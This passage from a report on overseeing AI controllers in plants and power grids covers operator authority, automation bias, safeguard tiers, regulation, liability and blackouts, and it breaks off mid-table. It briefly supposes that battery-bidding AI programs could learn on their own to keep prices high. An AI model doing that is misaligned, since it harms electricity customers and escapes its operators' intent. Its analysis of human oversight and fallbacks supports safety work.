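Operators also need to know why an AI controller acted. Otherwise they can see that a valve has moved but can't tell a clever move from a fault, as happened to the staff at Yokkaichi. Stewart and colleagues think even one line of text would help, such as saying that the AI adjusted a voltage regulator because high load had pushed the voltage past a threshold. They also cite a warning from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation that people often assume an AI reasons as they do. An operator who assumes this may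 think there is a good reason for a command that makes no sense.

Authority means that operators may stop the AI without asking anyone and won't get into trouble if the AI turns out to have been right. The operators at Yokkaichi phoned for permission, and Amazon's managers had to justify their overrides. If a shutdown means costly lost production, an operator who isn't sure of the company's support will probably wait for one more reading.

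*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to settle this beforehand. For each possible failure, a company would choose a measurable signal, an action it triggers and a person responsible for escalation. For the tank, a level above 3.5 metres might trigger a switch to the simple rule, with the shift supervisor responsible for escalation. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test the idea in a plant, but an outsider could easily check whether a company has such a list.

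Practice is the hardest of the four to keep up, because operators rarely need to take over from a good controller. In 2009 the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 iced over above the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flyable, but the crew held its nose too high and it stalled. It hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The copilots had not trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* cites this crash and Three Mile Island as signs that operators may be unable to take back control when automation fails.

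Lack of practice may also make people less willing to take manual control. *Understanding Is Key* summarises experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which participants tended to take manual control when they were more confident in themselves than in the automation. When faults made the plant too hard to run by hand, they used the automation even though it was unreliable. An operator who hasn't run a unit manually for two years may also rely on the automation when it most needs correcting.

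### Overseeing a relay that acts in a tenth of a second

Relays that clear severe faults within a tenth of a second act too quickly for a person to approve the trip first, even with practice. Someone with a finger already on a button needs about a quarter of a second to press it when a light comes on. An operator who has to read an alarm and check it against other measurements may need a minute or more.

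People therefore have to oversee a relay before and after it acts. Engineers choose its settings by simulating short circuits at different places. Technicians then feed the relay a known current and time how long it takes to trip. With the settings in the earlier example, it should take 1 second at twice its threshold current, so a relay that takes 1.4 seconds fails the test. After a real fault, engineers can compare the recorded current with the formula to check whether the relay was right to trip.

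This works well because the rule is short enough to write down. A learned relay would be harder to oversee at both stages. Stewart and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to test an AI for every situation that might arise on a grid, and that opaque models make events hard to analyse afterwards. Engineers could still replay thousands of recorded faults through the learned relay and keep a conventional one as a backup. But this check would depend on how varied the test cases were, whereas with a fixed formula engineers can calculate the relay's response to any current.

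### Supervising a machine that is usually right

Even when there is time for approval, the supervisor has to keep paying attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A related problem is complacency, which means checking the machine too rarely and so missing its failures. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that researchers have observed complacency in both experts and novices, and that it is more likely when the machine is highly reliable. In one experiment it describes, people caught more failures when the automation failed more often, but still fewer than people who did the whole task by hand.

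The North American Electric Reliability Corporation has warned grid companies that when a program's suggestions are nearly always good, approving them becomes a habit. If an AI makes 20 suggestions per shift and 99.9% of them are right, an operator will approve about 1,000 good suggestions, over 50 shifts, for each bad one. The operator is very unlikely to check the thousandth as carefully as the first.

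*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when people must suddenly take over from automation. In the experiment, 204 students worked as air traffic controllers in a simulator for three half-hour sessions. For half the students, the automation only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether to act. For the other half, it detected conflicts and moved one of the aircraft by itself. In both groups, the automation handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the other six.

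The students whose automation acted by itself took 12.1 seconds longer than the other group to resolve conflicts the automation had missed. Both groups caught about the same share of these conflicts, so the extra automation slowed people down without clearly making them miss more. The delay would matter little on the tank but a great deal if two aircraft were a minute apart.

Workload and fatigue also affected how well students intervened. Each one-point rise in workload above a student's own average, on a ten-point scale, made the student 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict. For fatigue, the figure was 1.4. Students were more likely to catch the automation's failures when they trusted it more than usual, the opposite of what one would expect if trust made them complacent. The experiment also didn't reproduce the same group's earlier finding that rising trust made people slower.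 Trust therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether someone is still paying attention.

These were students, not professionals, and their automation failed one time in five. A plant's controller might go months without a serious mistake, so its operators would have much less reason to watch it. The results are still consistent with a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which Griffiths and colleagues summarise. It found that more automation generally reduces workload and improves routine performance, but makes people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering from failures. Later studies include exceptions.

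Abbas and colleagues ran an experiment in a setting more like a refinery's control room. Their 47 participants operated a simulated formaldehyde plant through three emergencies of 15 to 18 minutes each. In one, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and participants had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. Everyone had the written procedures on screen. About half also had an AI that named the probable cause, sometimes before the alarm sounded, and recommended a setting.

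The participants with AI reacted faster, set off fewer alarms, reported less workload and kept closer to the prescribed actions. But their overall performance score was lower, and the plant ended up in about the same condition in both groups. According to the paper's abstract, the AI increased awareness of the situation, but in the detailed results awareness was lower with the AI. Eye tracking showed that participants with AI looked more at its suggestions and less at the procedures, which may explain the lower awareness. So it isn't clear that the advice helped them understand the plant.

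There is even less evidence about grid operators. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to test how AI advice affects operators in a simulated emergency. The method combines heart-rate measurements, questionnaires and a record of the operators' actions, but the paper reports results from only one pilot participant.

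A tool's design may make operators less likely to accept its advice out of habit. TenneT's GridOptions presents several switching plans instead of a single answer, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025). Operators have to compare the plans before choosing one, rather than just press "accept". But they used to come up with the plans themselves, and they may now overlook a good one that isn't on the list.

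### Do people lose the skill to take over?

The best measurements of lost skill come from medicine. Doctors who examine the bowel with a camera can use an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study covered 1,443 examinations done without the AI, some before the centres began using it routinely and some after. The share in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before to 22.4% after.

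That is a large drop in a few months, but the study didn't assign doctors or patients at random, and the later patients may have had fewer growths. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) then followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used such an AI. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using the AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be chance. The inexperienced doctors didn't get significantly worse either.

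So the evidence for rapid loss of skill is mixed, even in the field where it has been studied most directly. A doctor's work with this AI is also only loosely comparable to a control room operator's. The doctor still steers the camera and examines every image, while an operator whose column runs in closed loop may not touch its valves for months. It would be natural to expect the operator to lose skill faster, but no published study seems to have measured this among plant or grid operators. Companies could find out fairly cheaply by timing their operators in a simulator before an AI takes over a unit and every year afterwards.

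### The case for relieving the operator

Human control can also be dangerous. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps started automatically and would have kept the reactor core covered with water, but the operators misread the situation and reduced their flow. If the operators had been unable to override the pumps, the accident would probably have been much less serious.

According to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, automation has made flying significantly safer, even though pilots sometimes struggle when it fails. Abbas and colleagues describe an earlier control-room experiment in which 32 graduate students had to identify the right procedure for abnormal events at a nuclear plant. A support system reduced both their errors and their decision time by 25%. In Norway, an AI system raised inexperienced doctors' detection rate from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used it.

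Grid companies expect similar benefits. CIGRÉ, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group in 2022 to study how AI could help operators cope with too much data and a growing mental load. ERCOT says machine-learning recommendations could help its operators make faster and better-informed decisions in critical moments. Those are reasonable hopes rather than measured results. Stewart and colleagues add that operators under strain are more likely to misread a complicated grid, and that manual work can slow the response to an emergency.

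This supports giving operators help more strongly than it supports removing them. Most of the measured benefits come from routine work or from events the designers had anticipated, and the drawbacks appear when the automation itself fails. A company will overestimate the gain if it counts only the errors its operators no longer make. If it looks only at rare failures, it will keep people doing work that machines do better.

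Abbas and colleagues propose a program that would monitor the human operator. It would use the alarms and the operator's recent actions to estimate whether the operator was likely to fail, and if so, suggest automating part of the recovery. This might help an overwhelmed beginner. But the operator would have to approve the suggestion just when the program had rated them likely to fail, so their approval would be a weak safeguard.

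### Matching safeguards to the possible harm

A company can't give every program the protection a reactor needs, and it doesn't need to. Stewart and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory propose choosing safeguards according to how bad a failure could be. Customer messages can go out automatically. Actions that could cause severe harm need human supervision or approval where there is time for it, and a fallback to manual or conventional control.

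They rate the consequences of leaving AI out as well as those of AI going wrong:

| Use | If the AI fails or someone tampers with it | If the company doesn't use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting equipment failures | Lowest | Low |
| Finding faults on lines | Moderate to high | High |
| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Moderate |

On these ratings, a utility has good reason to use AI to find faults but should be wary of letting it control the grid by itself. But the ratings are qualitative judgements of how severe each failure would be and don't account for how likely it is. Stewart and colleagues also warn that the same use could deserve a different rating at another company.

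Under one proposal, no single AI would have sole responsibility for the most serious uses. A company could run several models with different designs or keep its traditional controls as a backup. Control should pass to a person or to conservative fixed rules if the AI's output is outside normal bounds or its confidence is low. The proposal also suggests running the AI in the public cloud for uses with low consequences and on devices in the field for those with high consequences, since a field device can respond quickly and keep working when communications fail.

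Engineers also have to decide what counts as safe. For the tank, stopping the inflow is nearly always the right choice, but a grid has no such simple answer. In dry and windy weather, Californian utilities sometimes cut off customers so that damaged lines can't start wildfires. A fallback that always kept the power on would be the wrong choice then. Stewart and colleagues argue that an AI must have the same priorities built in, and accept a temporary blackout to avoid deaths.

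They recommend introducing AI in phases, much as ENEOS did, starting with a "shadow mode" in which the AI suggests actions while people still make the decisions. Their example of a standard for moving to closed-loop control is 99% correct recommendations, which isn't strict enough by itself. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so about three would be wrong, and the percentage doesn't measure how much damage they could do. The standard should depend on how serious the worst mistakes in the trial were, as well as how many mistakes there were.

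Their advice on automatic checks also has a weak point. They want simple rules to test the AI's decisions before the system acts on them, but say companies can relax these checks as trust grows. Engineers can become complacent just as operators can. Keeping a check usually costs very little, and one that hasn't rejected anything for a year may still be the only thing that would stop a rare bad command.

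Manual control may be the least reliable part of the plan. Stewart and colleagues themselves think that modern grids are becoming too complex for people to manage unaided, so staff may be unable to take over where the consequences are worst. Conventional automation is often a more realistic fallback, with people choosing what it should do. A company can test either fallback before an emergency by switching the AI off for a planned shift, or by using a simulator if the real equipment is too important to risk.

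## What do laws and regulators require, and what can they see?

Companies choose many of their own safeguards, but the law requires others. Most of these requirements are older than the AI and apply to anything that sends a command, so a company can't avoid them by replacing a PID controller with a neural network. Laws written for AI have added little so far, and American regulators have only recently started asking utilities which AI systems they use.

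### Grid rules that cover any software

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's standards are mandatory for the high-voltage grid in the United States. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) enforces them, and fines can exceed $1 million a day per violation. The standards don't forbid AI, but they require grid companies to staff their real-time control desks with certified operators. That would be hard to reconcile with level 5 of the German scale, where the control room is empty.

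The corporation's cybersecurity standards matter more for AI that would open a breaker. They apply to any system with access to the grid's critical computers, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026). Such a system has to sit inside a protected network boundary or connect through a controlled entry point. Its owner has to restrict who can log in, check for weaknesses, record which software is installed and approve each change to it.

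Approving each change is awkward when the software keeps learning. The standard was written for ordinary software versions, so it isn't obvious whether retraining a neural network counts as a change. If it does, a program that retrained every day, like DeepMind's cooling controller, would need its owner's approval 365 times a year to run equipment at a major substation. The simplest way to comply is to freeze the model and update it a few times a year, which also gives engineers time to test each version.

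The strictest of these rules cover large facilities but not most local networks. Stewart and colleagues report that many smaller utilities have quickly adopted cloud software, and probably AI too, because regulators watch them less closely. A mistake on a small network affects fewer customers, but people outside the company are less likely to learn what caused it.

### Refineries, chemical plants and pipelines

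US workplace-safety rules cover sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals, such as 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas. Before such a site changes its equipment or technology, the company must write down the technical reason for the change and its effect on safety, update its procedures and train the staff. The only exception is replacing a part with one of the same kind. Giving an AI control of two valves that operators used to adjust by hand would almost certainly count as a change. The rules don't specify how the AI should make its decisions.

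The international standard IEC 61511 goes further into the engineering. It covers automatic safety systems in process plants, such as interlocks, and companies often follow it to show that they have used good practice. They first estimate how much protection a hazard needs, then give each safety function a level:

| Level | How often the function may fail when the plant needs it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 time in 10 and 1 in 100 |
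| 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

A fourth level exists, but process plants rarely use it. The tank's interlock, which fails one time in 100, is on the border between levels 1 and 2.

IEC 61511 limits how much engineers can rely on the ordinary control system, where an AI like the one at Yokkaichi operates. Unless they build that system to the same standard as the interlocks, they must assume that it fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, and they can't credit it with reducing a risk more than tenfold.

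These limits apply however well the AI has performed. Suppose the tank's owner will accept a spill once in 10,000 years. If the controller is assumed to fail dangerously every 11 years, the other barriers together must fail no more than about one time in 900. Three years of perfect operation by the AI don't change this calculation, so the owner can't use them to justify a cheaper interlock.

An interlock based on machine learning would be harder to justify. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the more general standard behind IEC 61511, advised against using AI to correct faults in safety software above safety integrity level 1. In practice, a company can let AI run the process if a simpler system can still shut the process down.

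US pipeline rules are written for a human controller, defined as a "qualified individual" who operates the pipeline remotely and is accountable for doing so. (Elsewhere in this report, "controller" means a machine.) The company has to set out this person's authority, limit their working hours, review the alarms and check that the SCADA screens match the equipment in the field. An AI could run a pump under these rules, but the company couldn't name it as the accountable controller.

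Security orders for critical pipelines followed the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which led the company to shut down its main fuel line to the US East Coast. The orders require companies to separate office networks from control networks. An AI agent that reads office emails and commands pumps would need a connection between the two networks.

### What the EU counts as a safety component

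The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. For infrastructure, it lists as high-risk any AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Oil and warehouses aren't on the list. An AI at a refinery could be high-risk only under other rules, such as the EU's rules for machinery.

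Under the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, a component counts as a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect people or equipment and that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. Its examples include a system that monitors water pressure and one that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guide also gives the fire alarm example.

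Suppose a gas company uses two AI programs at a station that lowers the pressure before gas enters a town. One adjusts a valve to hold the pressure at its set point. The other closes a separate valve if the pressure gets dangerously high. The second is clearly a safety component. The first also seems to meet the definition, because its failure could hurt people. But the station can't work without something regulating the pressure, so the introductory text suggests that the first program is not a safety component.

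Under the Commission's draft guidelines, an infrastructure system is high-risk only if it meets several conditions at once. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls this a "narrow gateway". The Act could therefore cover learned interlocks, which engineers already have good reasons to avoid, but leave out many of the learned controllers that companies use.

The EU has also narrowed its high-risk rules for AI in products. According to the European Parliament's summary, a product whose AI only assists users or optimises performance won't automatically face the high-risk duties. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives 2 August 2028 as the date this provision starts to apply. "Optimises performance" fairly describes most AI in refineries and cooling plants. Whether such a product escapes the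 duties should depend on what happens when the optimiser fails, since a program that saves steam can also overheat a column.

### Oversight, records and a postponed deadline

The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can supervise it while it runs, understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, overrule its output and stop it. The company that uses it must assign this supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements are close to what the tank's operator needs, but they can't guarantee 17 minutes to act.

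The Act doesn't require a person to approve each command, so delegated control is legal. Self-directed control of a high-risk system would be illegal because the people responsible couldn't stop it.

A high-risk system must also record events automatically, so that investigators can find out when it became dangerous. Both the developer and the user must keep any logs they control for at least six months. A program that acts every five minutes makes about 52,000 decisions in that time. Six months may be too short, because ERCOT found that some errors in the data behind its market prices could go unnoticed for longer. By the time such an error was found, a company that kept logs only for the legal minimum might have deleted the first signs of it.

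The Act may influence how companies design AI even where it has no legal force. For example, Picault and Goubet cite it as a reason for human oversight of RTE's grid-study agent, which works in a simulation and probably isn't a safety component.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk infrastructure systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU published amendments on 24 July that took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties for infrastructure now start on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Those for AI built into products start on 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament's summary, the EU delayed the duties so that technical standards and other support would be ready first.

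Older systems may be exempt from the new duties for much longer. The Act has a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market, and the amendments clarify its scope, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. These systems generally come under the duties only if their design changes significantly. Control equipment can last 20 years, so a learned controller installed in 2027 could run into the 2040s without meeting them.

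### Advice from cybersecurity agencies

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance has four main principles: understand the AI, use it only where the benefits justify the risks, test it and assign responsibility for it, and keep people and fail-safes in the system.

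Its practical advice is more useful than its principles. It recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI rather than giving the AI permanent access to the network. It also recommends asking suppliers which of their products contain AI and whether the customer can turn it off, and it strongly advises against letting large language models make safety decisions.

The guidance is voluntary. A company that let a language-model agent run a pump would be ignoring some of it, but wouldn't be breaking a law by doing so. After an accident, though, a court might compare the company's precautions with those the agencies recommended.

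### New York asks for a list

Stewart and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that there was no widespread regulation of AI in the US electricity sector and that rules would not keep up with its adoption. This was still largely true a year later. In June 2026, the US president ordered federal agencies to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse for infrastructure companies and to strengthen federal systems against AI-enabled threats. The order helps companies defend themselves but doesn't limit what their own AI may control.

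As of August 2026, no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, Mondaq reported. Only Arizona had opened a formal inquiry. It asked electricity, gas and water companies how they used AI for forecasting, procurement and planning, and expected to hold a workshop in October.

New York went further on 17 September, when its Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days. The order covers gas, water and electricity companies (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Officials told WXXI News that it was one of the first efforts of its kind in the country (*New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*).

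The commission wants to know how utilities use AI and what type they use, such as machine learning or generative AI. The known uses include inspecting equipment, predicting outages and serving customers. Dennis DiBari of the state's Department of Public Service said that a failed or badly configured AI in critical infrastructure "represents a new risk category" for the commission to consider. For now, the order requires utilities to describe their AI but doesn't restrict it. The commission will use the reports to decide what rules it needs.

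National Grid, one of the affected companies, said it would supply the inventory. The first reports were due around 16 November, but no news coverage of their contents seems to have appeared by early December. The public therefore doesn't know whether any New York utility listed a system that sends commands to equipment.

### Connecticut asks who is supervising

On 13 October Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, asked the state's utility regulator to open a similar review. Two large utility companies, Avangrid and Eversource, had mentioned AI in public statements, but Tong and Coleman wrote in their petition that the extent of its use was "unclear". Tong said the state needed to know "exactly where, why and how" utilities were using AI, according to Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe*.

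The petition asks for each system's objective and level of human oversight, which makes it more useful than a plain list of systems. It covers storm response, demand forecasts, purchasing, and the running of grids, power plants and water treatment works. It also includes outside suppliers, which matters because a utility may buy a tool without knowing that it contains AI.

Its evidence of danger is weaker. Tong and Coleman point to California wildfires that grew ten times larger than a utility's AI had forecast, and to conventional weather models that predicted a February storm better than AI models did. Both are good reasons to check forecasts, which can affect how many repair crews a utility calls in, but neither is an example of AI operating equipment badly.

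The regulator does not appear to have decided on the petition yet. In November, after a series of technology outages across the country, two leaders of the state senate called on utilities to testify at a hearing in 2027. One of them, Bob Duff, also said that an intruder had gained access to personal and financial data at Eversource in April, according to WSHU's *CT legislators want assurances utility companies are prepared for service outages* (2026). There was no evidence that the national outages were cyberattacks, and a theft of customer data is little evidence of who can open a breaker. Still, these events have made legislators more interested in what utilities' computers do.

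### How little did regulators know?

In autumn 2026, regulators in both states had to ask for an inventory of the AI their utilities used. Neither state had a complete official list, so neither could have said with confidence how much of that AI acted without approval. This doesn't mean that utilities were hiding autonomous systems. Regulators already knew a great deal about relays, power plants and reliability, but they hadn't recorded which software had learned its behaviour.

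The new reports may leave large gaps because they cover utilities, while much of the AI that directly controls equipment belongs to other companies. A battery owner's bidding program, a data centre's cooling system and a refinery's column controller could all fall outside a review of utilities. New York's grid operator, which dispatches the state's power plants, answers mainly to FERC rather than the state commission.

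A regulator also learns very little from the label "machine learning", which a utility could use for a program that forecasts tomorrow's demand or for one that changes voltages every five minutes. To tell them apart, a regulator would need to ask whether the program can change equipment settings, what limits it has and how it can be stopped. Connecticut's questions about objectives and oversight cover part of this.

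Howard Gugel, a senior vice president at the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets the industry's standards, said in November that companies were increasingly evaluating AI for operations, engineering and planning. He listed governance and operational risk among the new concerns, according to Riley in *EPRI unveils AI-Power Exchange for high-level stakeholders*. Gugel will co-chair a forum that EPRI has set up on AI and the power system. The forum should help regulators share information, but membership is by invitation and it can't compel companies to answer questions.

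### How much should the public see?

Customers pay for the grid and suffer when it fails, so they have a strong claim to know what controls it. Public lists also let outsiders notice errors and compare companies. The campaign group EDRi makes a similar argument about Europe in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026). Under the 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act, developers must still register systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, even if they have decided the systems are not high-risk. But the amendments reduced the information developers must publish, which EDRi says will make AI harder to track across countries.

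The EU Act already limits what the public can see about AI in infrastructure. Companies must register high-risk infrastructure systems with national authorities instead of in the EU's public database. An official will be able to look up a gas network safety system that uses machine learning, but a customer may not be able to.

Security is the best argument for this secrecy. A list showing which program controls which substation, how it connects to the network and what would make it shut down would help an attacker choose a target. Companies also worry that competitors will learn their trade secrets, such as the reward function of a controller that took two years to tune. Mondaq warns power generators that sharing operating data with an AI supplier under a poor contract can endanger their legal protection.

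But these arguments apply much more to the details than to the basic facts. ENEOS and Yokogawa have published the basic facts about the Yokkaichi controller, but not its reward formula. Utilities could publish a similar summary for each use of AI, stating whether it commands equipment, what kind, who approves its limits and what takes over if it fails. They could give the regulator the locations, settings and network diagrams in confidence. New York already lets companies request confidential treatment of trade secrets and sensitive infrastructure information, so the state could do this without a new law.

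### Which failures get reported

Regulators could also learn about AI from accidents, but most reporting rules depend on the damage or on whether somebody broke into a computer.

| Event | Who must be told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A serious US pipeline accident | The federal government | An hour after the company confirms it |
| An uncontrolled loss of 300 MW or more of US demand for at least 15 minutes | The Department of Energy | An hour |
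| A substantial cyber incident at a US infrastructure company | CISA, once its new rules take effect | 72 hours |
| A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system in the EU, from December 2027 | The national authority | Usually 15 days; two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |

Suppose the tank's AI closes the outlet by mistake and the interlock stops the inflow at 4.5 metres. Nobody is hurt, nothing spills and no hacker is involved, so none of these rules would apply. If the tank held a chemical covered by the US workplace-safety rules and the incident could realistically have caused a disaster, the company would have to start an investigation within 48 hours and keep the report for five years, but it wouldn't have to send the report to the government.

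Regulators may never hear about near misses, the failures they could learn most from. A near miss reveals a weakness before anyone dies, and the AI supplier may have sold the same program to 50 other plants, which would share that weakness. In aviation, pilots and controllers report close calls through confidential schemes. A similar scheme for AI in control rooms would probably be more useful than another inventory, because it would show how the systems behave as well as where they are.

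### Who pays

A company generally remains responsible for what its equipment does, even when software makes the decisions. If a battery owner has promised 50 MW for two hours during a shortage and its bidding program has left the battery empty, a penalty of $5,000 per megawatt-hour means the owner owes $500,000 for the 100 MWh it didn't deliver. The market operator can charge that penalty without finding out whether a person or a neural network was at fault.

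Even unintentional violations of grid reliability standards can bring large penalties. When the authorities set the amount, they consider the company's past record, whether it reported the violation itself and whether it had a proper compliance programme. Lawyers still debate whether a violation caused by AI exposes a company to the same enforcement as one caused by a person, according to Mondaq. A company that can't explain why its AI acted as it did will find it harder to show that it was controlling the risk.

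Intent matters more in market manipulation because FERC's rule is aimed at fraud and deception. This leaves a gap if battery programs learn to keep prices high without being told to, since investigators might find no person who planned it. Mondaq warns that even unintentional coordination could lead to accusations of collusion, and advises companies to keep audit trails and human oversight. Those records would protect an honest company and help FERC see what the programs had learned.

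Victims of physical damage could sue the AI's supplier for a defective product or the plant's owner for poor testing and supervision. If the AI controlled something exceptionally dangerous, a US court might hold the owner liable without proof of carelessness. Blame may be hard to divide. Suppose the supplier trained a tank's controller properly, the owner later widened its operating limits, a contractor forgot to test the interlock, and the tank spilled. Each could argue that the spill wouldn't have happened without the others.

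A new EU product liability directive will make some of these claims easier. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products sold after 9 December 2026. An injured person won't have to prove that the developer was careless, and a court can order a company to disclose evidence. The directive doesn't cover a factory's lost production, so businesses will still depend on their contracts and insurance, but Mondaq notes that standard US liability and property policies may exclude losses caused by AI.

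## Can people lose control without any system seeking it?

A region sometimes loses power even though every device follows its settings and every operator follows the procedure. In such an accident, people who have the right to overrule a machine may be unable to do so. This isn't self-directed control, because no program has changed its goals or resisted anyone.

The strongest case for worry is that people are already losing control without any system seeking it. Automatic equipment can finish acting before an operator has read the first alarm. Programs also react to one another, so engineers can't predict what thousands of them will do together by testing each one alone. And a company can depend on its software so heavily that switching it off would do more damage than leaving it on.

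### A model grid where nobody means harm

Most of the evidence on how AI users on a grid affect one another comes from models. Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapted an older game-theory model of a grid for RAND. Its players are generators, which decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which decide how much power their customers use. Generators try to keep costs down, aggregators gain by supplying more, and every player pays a penalty when the whole grid is out of balance. The measure of welfare is roughly:

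welfare = aggregators' benefits − generators' costs − λ × |power produced − power used or lost|

The constant λ is large, so imbalances lower total welfare sharply. If λ were 1,000, an imbalance of 50 MW would lower it by 50,000. Each player's payoff includes the same penalty, so a move that improves one player's payoff improves total welfare by the same amount, and no player can gain from a move that lowers it.

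Each simulation repeats four steps:

1. Cut some players off from the communication network at random.
2. Pick one player at random. If it is still connected, it may change its output or consumption.
3. That player compares its options, assuming that everyone else stays put, and usually picks the best.
4. The other players keep their previous choices.

The word "usually" matters, because players choose by chance, with better options more likely:

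chance of an option = exp(T × its payoff) / sum of exp(T × payoff) over all options

A higher T makes mistakes rarer. If T is 1 and three options are worth 10, 8 and 5, a player picks the best one 88% of the time and the worst about 0.6% of the time.

The "AI" in this model is an advantage that some players have and others lack, not learned software. Tapia and colleagues tested four advantages separately: a wider choice of options, more frequent turns, a lower risk of losing the connection, and a higher T. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each set-up. Only the wider choice caused a decline. It let players jump to any level, while the others could make only small changes to what they were already doing.

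| Players with the wider choice | Welfare (the best possible is near zero) |
|---|---|
| None | Settled at about −970,000 |
| 1 generator and 1 aggregator | Rose slowly to about −15,000 |
| 3 of each | Rose faster, to about −16,000, and stayed fairly steady |
| 6, 10 or 12 of each | Rose quickly, but more runs then fell towards a stable level of about −4.5 million |

A few players that could make larger changes therefore helped a lot, but too many did harm. If a player limited to 10 MW at a time makes a mistake, the next player can cancel it in one turn. If a player that can make larger changes wrongly cuts 300 MW, neighbours limited to 10 MW need 30 turns to restore it, and another player may make a mistake in the meantime.

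RAND's popular account says that operators without AI struggled to respond to these moves. The working paper puts more weight on how those operators' small steps acted as a buffer against everyone's mistakes.

Tapia and colleagues warn that AI could make a grid less efficient if its possible actions are unconstrained, a large enough share of operators use it, and it has some chance of making a clearly inefficient decision. On a real grid, the last condition always holds and the share of operators using AI is growing, but actions are rarely unconstrained. A power plant can change its output only so fast, control systems reject commands outside their limits, and a grid company can instruct many plants at once. Tapia and colleagues suggest that this kind of central authority might reverse the loss of efficiency.

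The model has other weaknesses. Tapia and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce the original model's results. In the set-up that caused damage, AI players had more options but were no better at avoiding bad ones, although software that can evaluate every option might also make fewer mistakes. That could overstate the harm, but the model also leaves out power lines that overload and bring down others, which could understate it. The model shows how well-meaning players could cause a grid to fail, but not how likely that is.

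### Two hours without an alarm

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. At 2.14 that afternoon, a programming error had stopped the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a grid company in Ohio. The operators' screens showed no sign of the failure, so the lack of alarms looked the same as normal operation.

Over the next hour and a half, three major lines sagged into overgrown trees, and relays disconnected them. Neighbouring companies phoned about the problems, but FirstEnergy's operators saw nothing wrong on their screens. Its IT staff restarted some failed computers without checking with the control room that the alarms worked. MISO, which oversaw the region, had a program that could have revealed the danger, but the analyst who repaired it had forgotten to turn its automatic runs back on.

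A US-Canadian task force later concluded that operators could have prevented the blackout by cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before another important line failed at 4.06 p.m. After that, relays disconnected lines and power plants across the region within about seven minutes, too fast for people to coordinate a response.

The operators therefore had nearly two hours to act, and they had the authority and the switches to do so, but they lacked the information they needed. The software that failed was conventional and didn't control any equipment.

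### Half a minute in Spain

The operators in Spain and Portugal had much less time on 28 April 2025. According to Digital Substation, the grid companies' calculations that morning had shown that the system could survive the loss of any single component. By 12.33 p.m. both countries were in blackout.

The cause was high voltage, which had never before caused a blackout in Europe. Power had been swinging back and forth across the grid, and operators calmed the swings with measures that the Spanish and French grid companies had agreed beforehand. The measures worked, but they also left some lines more lightly loaded, which raises voltage. Many wind and solar plants couldn't help because they ran in a mode that didn't respond to voltage, and some conventional plants gave less help than the rules required. The last half-minute went as follows, according to Digital Substation and ENTSO-E's *Expert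 Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from the association of European grid companies:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
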